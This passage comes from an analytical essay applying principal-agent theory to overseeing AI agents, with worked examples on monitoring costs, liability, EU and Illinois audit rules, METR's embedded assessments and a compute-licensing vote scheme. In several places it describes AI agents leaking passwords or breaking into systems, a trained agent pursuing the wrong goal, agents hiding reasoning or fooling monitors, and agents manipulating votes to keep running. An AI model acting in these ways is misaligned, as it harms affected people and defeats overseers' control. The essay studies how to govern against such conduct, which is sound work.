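Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that simulation can leave both sides worse off when their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose a seller's agent offers an item that cost the seller $60, the buyer values it at $100, and they would normally agree on $80. A buyer who can simulate the agent learns that it will accept $61 and offers only that. If taking part costs the seller another $5, the seller stays away, and the buyer misses out on the $20 gain from the normal deal.

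An AI agent that forgets what it learned can offer stronger confidentiality than an employee who signs an agreement. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a medical AI system looking for blood donors could delete everything it learned about unsuitable candidates. An agent could also assess an inventor's idea for an investor and then forget it, so the inventor could seek funding without revealing the idea to someone who might steal it. A company can't promise this kind of confidentiality if it also keeps a full log of what the agent learned.

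Employers give workers discretion because instructions can't cover every case, and better records don't change that. Kolt notes that the common law expects an agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask what the principal wants. He suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to ask. Each question takes up the principal's time, so a company might require agents to ask only before actions it can't undo.

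### Would abler agents keep more for themselves?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much very capable agents could gain at their principals' expense. AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which some AI systems pursue flawed measures of what people want and others seek influence, until people lose control. Economist Robin Hanson interpreted this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. He argued that economists already have a large and robust literature on agency problems, so anyone who thinks AI will be radically different should explain why.

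Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that the principal-agent literature can't settle the question, because its models rarely include agents much more capable than their principals and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Christiano also told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, since agents could collect ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence or even to enter into conflict with people. Principal-agent models don't cover that later use, because they calculate only what an agent gains from a task.

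Hanson answered that critics could make the same complaint about the assumptions of any theory. He added that human principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so economists would have had good reason to include unawareness in their models if models without it explained real agency problems badly. Carlier and Davidson had consulted economists who thought they learned little from models of unawareness, because the conclusions followed almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

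One reader asked why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent, since agents competing for work would bid it away. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim from agents will gain rents to agents could gain them. In the mining example, if several miners had savings, they would bid up to $10 for the job, and the owner would recover the whole rent even though she still couldn't see anyone dig. An agent therefore keeps a rent only if its principal can't see its actions and can't charge it for the job.

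Another objection to Hanson was that principal-agent theory assumes enforceable contracts, which very capable AI systems might ignore. A reader responded that the "contract" with an AI system is its motivation, which developers set directly. This response holds only if developers can set that motivation accurately, and the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin shows that they sometimes can't.

More recent models cover part of the gap that Carlier and Davidson identified. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI system knows the true probabilities when its designer doesn't, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* allows the principal to be uncertain about what the agent believes. But in both, the principal can list the possibilities in advance, so neither covers an agent that finds an option nobody had considered.

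What agents can accumulate across tasks may matter more to a company than how much they gain from one task. Employees keep their savings, whereas an operator can reclaim an agent's unused computing budget, cancel its permissions and clear its memory after every task, leaving it little to carry into the next. This protection weakens as companies give agents lasting memories, accounts and money.

### How far ordinary management goes

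Kolt concludes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents, which work faster than people can follow and make decisions that people can't interpret. He cites legal scholars who consider it circular to rely on people to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

Lee thinks that companies can keep control by making agents submit proposals for people to review before anyone carries them out. Review would often add little to the total time, because most important decisions depend on slow physical processes. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes 18 months, a month of review adds less than 6 per cent. Review would add a far larger proportion to a software change that takes minutes to install, but Lee notes that banks and health care providers already accept slow approval because their mistakes are so damaging. His argument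 is weakest for misconduct, because an agent can break into another company's systems without submitting a proposal.

*AI & Humans*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, also finds ordinary management useful. Its main example is a research tool that Anthropic built from teams of agents. The agents worked best with clear objectives, specified outputs and defined boundaries, as employees often do. Running them in parallel improved research speed by 90 per cent, according to Anthropic, but teams were a poor fit for work in which the agents depended heavily on one another. These agents were trying to help, so the example doesn't show that the same methods would restrain agents with other aims.

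Schneier and Sanders also write that AI models respond to incentives much as people do, and mention early ChatGPT users who seemed to get better answers by offering a tip. Kolt, who doubts that AI agents have self-interest, cites a test of tipping in support. A model can't spend a tip, so if the offer did improve the answers, it worked as an instruction rather than as pay. One reader of the essay compared AI systems to an intern who has to be retrained after every tea break. Coaching an agent has little value if it forgets the lesson, but a company can add the lesson to every copy's instructions at once.

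Hadfield and Koh caution against treating AI agents as if they were human, and add that small differences in behaviour may grow when many agents interact. Training can also have effects that a manager would not expect in an employee. In one case they describe, a language model trained to write insecure code suggested hiring an assassin when a user mentioned marital troubles. A company that retrains an agent to correct one fault should therefore also check its behaviour in unrelated tasks.

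Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose adapting organisation theory to machines. They would keep a principle if a system of agents performs better with it than with an alternative, on average over a set of tasks. In medicine, for example, a designer could give each agent a speciality, like the doctors in a hospital, or make each responsible for certain steps in a standard procedure. Specialities help the system choose the right experts for a patient, while fixed steps make errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce. Existing theory doesn't cover some problems with language models, such as how they play assigned roles inconsistently over long exchanges.

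A company could use the same kind of comparison to test any employment institution, but average performance in a short trial can be misleading. Suppose a separate approver reduces output by 2 per cent but prevents an accident that would happen about once in 1,000 days and lose the company 100 days' output. Over 1,000 days, the company loses 20 days' output by using the approver but avoids losing 100. Yet a 30-day trial without the approver has only a 3 per cent chance of including an accident, so the comparison would almost certainly make the approver look not worth having.

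## Oversight of the companies that run the agents

If a company drops its separate approver and an accident then stops its output, the company bears the loss. But when an agent leaks customers' passwords or breaks into another firm's systems, much of the loss falls on other people. The public therefore also has a principal-agent problem. It relies on the company to control the agents, while the company profits from them, decides what to record and examine, and chooses how much to disclose. Kolt notes that outsiders know little about how leading developers design their agents and test them for safety. The company's interests also differ from the public's. Ajeya Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies have an intense incentive to reach the market slightly before a competitor, which matters much less to their customers or the government.

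### When a company monitors too little

Suppose an incident caused by a company's agents would cost the company $1 million in repairs and lost work, and do $9 million of damage to other people. The company can choose among three levels of monitoring.

| | None | Basic | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident each year | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Yearly cost of monitoring | $0 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
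| Company's expected loss from incidents | $200,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Company's total cost | $200,000 | $130,000 | $420,000 |
| Total cost to everyone, including the company | $2,000,000 | $850,000 | $600,000 |

The company does best with basic monitoring, but the public would want thorough monitoring. Moving from basic to thorough monitoring costs an extra $350,000 a year and cuts expected losses by $60,000 for the company and $600,000 for everyone combined. A company will monitor less than the public wants whenever the next improvement costs more than it saves the company but less than it saves everyone.

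Reputation can close the gap. If an incident would also drive away customers worth $5 million to the company, thorough monitoring would save it $360,000 and be worth buying. But customers leave only if they hear about the incident, and the company has some control over whether they do.

### Making the company pay for harm

Liability can work without anyone outside seeing how the company monitors its agents. Victims need to show only that the company's agents harmed them. If the company had to pay for all $9 million of damage, its costs would match the public's and it would choose thorough monitoring.

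In practice the company may expect to pay less than the full damage, because some victims never learn which agent harmed them, and lawsuits are slow and uncertain. If it expects to pay half of the damage on average, thorough monitoring saves it $330,000 but costs an extra $350,000. It will switch to thorough monitoring only if it expects to pay at least about 54 per cent. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $4 million would also stay with basic monitoring, however much a court ordered it to pay.

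*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* explains that courts can hold the supplier of a defective product liable for harm even if the supplier was careful. For harm caused by a service, they usually apply a negligence rule, which asks whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services, and the paper suggests that negligence rules may suit agents better as they become more autonomous.

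A negligence rule can change the company's choice even if victims recover only half of their losses. Suppose courts treat thorough monitoring as reasonable care, so a company that provides it owes no damages. Basic monitoring then costs the company $490,000 a year on average, including damages, and thorough monitoring costs $420,000, so the cheaper choice is thorough monitoring. But the court has to find out how closely the company monitored its agents, and most of that evidence is in the company's files.

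Courts must also decide which company should pay, since one may have built the model, another turned it into an agent and a third deployed it. Ordinary agency law tends to base a principal's liability on how much control it had over the agent. Kolt quotes a warning that operators of AI programs could then escape liability by failing to control them. He considers it more practical to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

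Because AI agents are so unpredictable, he also questions the usual rule that a negligent principal is liable only for foreseeable harm. That rule could favour a company that examined few of its records and so had little warning of harm.

### Required records and human oversight

Regulators can act before anyone suffers harm if the law requires companies to keep records and regulators can check that those records exist and are complete. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they log events automatically and people can oversee them effectively. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

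Most of these duties will not apply until after 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the main high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the changes due on 2 December 2026 as two new prohibitions and a transparency duty for systems that generate synthetic content.

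The high-risk rules can apply to an agent that a company uses only internally. An agent built to rank the company's own job applicants, for example, is high-risk because of what it does. A coding agent at the same company generally isn't high-risk, even if it has access to every customer's password. Much of the internal research and engineering work described earlier therefore falls outside these logging duties.

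Somebody also has to examine the logs that the law requires. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that people should lead audits. They object to a cycle in which companies add a new automated system to control each existing one, leaving people less and less to decide.

Agents produce too much output for people to read, but people can choose what the monitors look for, test how often the monitors fail and judge the serious cases. Almeida and colleagues also want companies to record the objectives that people give their agents, so that responsibility can be traced to a person. Recording them would take little effort and help explain many log entries. For example, if agent 4127 opened the password file because a manager told it to, the company should correct the manager.

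### Independent audits

An auditor has to see how the company selected its records as well as what they contain. Suppose a company has 100,000 records of alerts, and staff ignored a real violation in 2 per cent of them. An auditor who draws 100 records at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of those cases. If the company picks the 100, it can easily leave out all of those cases. The auditor also needs evidence that the list of 100,000 is complete.

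The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. When Illinois passed the law, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law required independent audits.

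The Act deals with several of the problems above. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), auditors must be independent and experienced, have access to all the materials they need, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees get an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on what it has done about them. They could report problems that an auditor would miss, since they know which records the company never kept.

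Unlike many rules for AI products, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* covers some agents used only inside a company. It requires developers to explain how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

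The law's coverage is still narrow. It does not cover a bank that runs 1,000 agents on another company's model, because the bank is not a frontier developer. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, which an earlier version of the bill described in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An agent that steals a password file would probably not qualify. Because each developer writes its own safety framework, an auditor may find that a company has complied fully with a weak one.

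Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. Private citizens can't sue under it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a provision that may let a developer meet some of its duties by complying with federal rules that are at least as strict.

Auditors can have their own conflict of interest, because the developer hires them. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it reports a serious fault. If it says nothing, the fault has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light later. The auditor then has reason to stay silent unless exposure would cost it more than $10 million. Exposure might cost that much if a regulator could withdraw the auditor's licence. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license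 and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### Assessors inside the company

Some evidence is too sensitive for a company to send to an outside auditor. METR has therefore been trying what it calls embedded assessments, in which its staff work on the company's premises with data they couldn't examine elsewhere. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that METR had done or was arranging such assessments with several companies.

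The pilots cover three kinds of work. The first is investigating incidents, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. The second is trying to get harmful actions past a company's monitors, to find out what a capable agent could do without being caught. In the third, METR assesses how quickly a company's research is advancing and how close its systems are to capabilities that nobody could manage safely. METR also wants to assess training, which the Hugging Face investigation left out, to find out whether agents are learning to hide their reasoning or fool their monitors.

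METR has no formal authority to assess AI companies, so it relies on contracts with those that want its help. They may want it because their researchers value it or because they want to prove that they have fixed a problem. A company with something to hide can refuse an assessment, and one that dislikes its assessment can refuse another. The public is therefore likely to learn most from these assessments about companies that already have some reason to be open.

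Even a company willing to be assessed may not want to publish what the assessors find. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that a company can't show that it trains its models safely without revealing how it trains them, which may be its most valuable secret. Cotra replied that society has to weigh that secrecy against the public's need to know, and could require companies to publish even if they lose some trade secrets. The Illinois Act is more protective, and excludes anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets from its official report on safety incidents.

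Cotra also suggested a compromise in which a company could publish its principles for choosing training environments and checking them for ways to cheat, while outside experts examined the environments themselves. Competitors would learn the principles but not the details of the environments. The experts would tell the public whether they thought the company had followed its principles, and the public would have to trust their competence and independence.

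Skilled staff may be hard to find in government. Cotra praised the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but said they work under constraints such as low pay. Patel worried that unskilled inspectors could make matters worse by pushing companies to cover up problems. Cotra shared the concern and gave two examples from the Hugging Face incident. There was pressure to stop testing models' hacking abilities altogether, which would leave companies knowing less about those abilities. The model involved was also shut away, though researchers could have learned a great deal from testing it further under better security.

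Regulators could reduce this problem by penalising companies more for failing to look for or report violations than for finding them. Otherwise, a company that monitors thoroughly receives more penalties than one that does only basic monitoring, and the gap in the earlier table grows.

### Letting affected people decide whether an agent runs

All of these remedies leave the company to decide whether its agents keep running. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose giving that decision to the people an agent affects, by letting them control its computing power. Their proposal is a mathematical model, and they suggest that it would suit an agent such as one that allocates electricity in a city. It works in repeated periods:

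1. Outside evaluators set a ceiling on the computing power the agent may use. The operator posts a bond, a sum it will lose if the agent does verified harm.
2. Residents whose identities have been verified contribute to a fund for running the agent or a fund for stopping it. They use a separate currency that the agent can't hold.
3. At the deadline, the system takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares the total. If support is high enough, and far enough ahead of opposition, the agent may run.
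4. The agent receives a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. More support means a larger budget, up to the ceiling. The chip itself stops the agent when the budget or the time runs out.
5. Afterwards the hardware confirms which model ran and how much computing power it used. An auditor or a body like a court decides whether it did harm, and people can challenge the finding. If it did, the bond compensates residents who objected and were harmed.

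Taking square roots favours the side with more people. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 units in total, but they score (5 × √4)² = 100 and the opponent scores 36.

An agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue. Suppose the agent needs a lead of 60 to start and 30 to continue, and it starts with a lead of 64. In the next period, a second opponent contributes 4 units, which raises the opposition to (6 + 2)² = 64 and cuts the lead to 36. The agent keeps running, though it couldn't have started with that lead. If a third opponent then contributes 1 unit, the lead falls to 19 and the agent has to stop.

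Few companies would volunteer for this. Regulators could require it, or a cooperative could adopt it because its members want control. To make it more attractive, Chandra and colleagues would limit an operator's liability to the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. This cap could bring back the original problem. In the earlier example, a bond of $3 million would leave the company with only $4 million to lose from an incident, so it would choose basic monitoring again. To prevent that, the bond would have to exceed about $4.8 million, even if every incident led to a finding of harm.

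The vote could also be captured. If the opponent with 36 units registered under nine names and contributed 4 units under each, the opposition would score 324 instead of 36. The scheme assumes that some other system prevents this. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences could also ignore the vote, so Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among representatives or giving it to a regulator or another trusted body.

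They consider manipulation by the agent the most serious unsolved problem. An agent could win votes by persuading residents, faking public support or behaving especially well before a deadline. One more supporter contributing 4 units would raise support from 100 to 144. Judging harm by evidence instead of opinion would help, but only where somebody can establish what happened. It is much easier to check whether the electricity stayed on than whether an agent moderated an online forum fairly.

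Compensation also has a gap, because it goes only to people who paid to object, and they don't get that payment back if the agent runs. A resident who didn't know the agent might harm her would receive nothing. Somebody has to decide who counts as affected, and a small or unrepresentative turnout would weaken the result. Kolt raises the same difficulty about agents in general, since users, developers and the public may want different things from them.

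Almeida and colleagues would involve people earlier, while the rules are being written. They favor many local experiments, with direct participation and human supervision, over large councils of interest groups. Their example is Australia's GovAI platform, which lets public servants test AI tools in controlled settings. Public servants know their work well, but they aren't necessarily the people whose benefits or services an agent will make decisions about.

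Controlling an agent's computing power also limits the amount it can do more than the kinds of action it can take. Opening a password file takes very little computing power, so even the smallest licence would allow it. Chandra and colleagues therefore restrict their proposal to agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the computing power they use, and they exclude weapons and general consumer chatbots. An AI laboratory could use a simpler version as an internal checkpoint for a risky agent, but that version would drop most of the public participation and leave the decision with the company.
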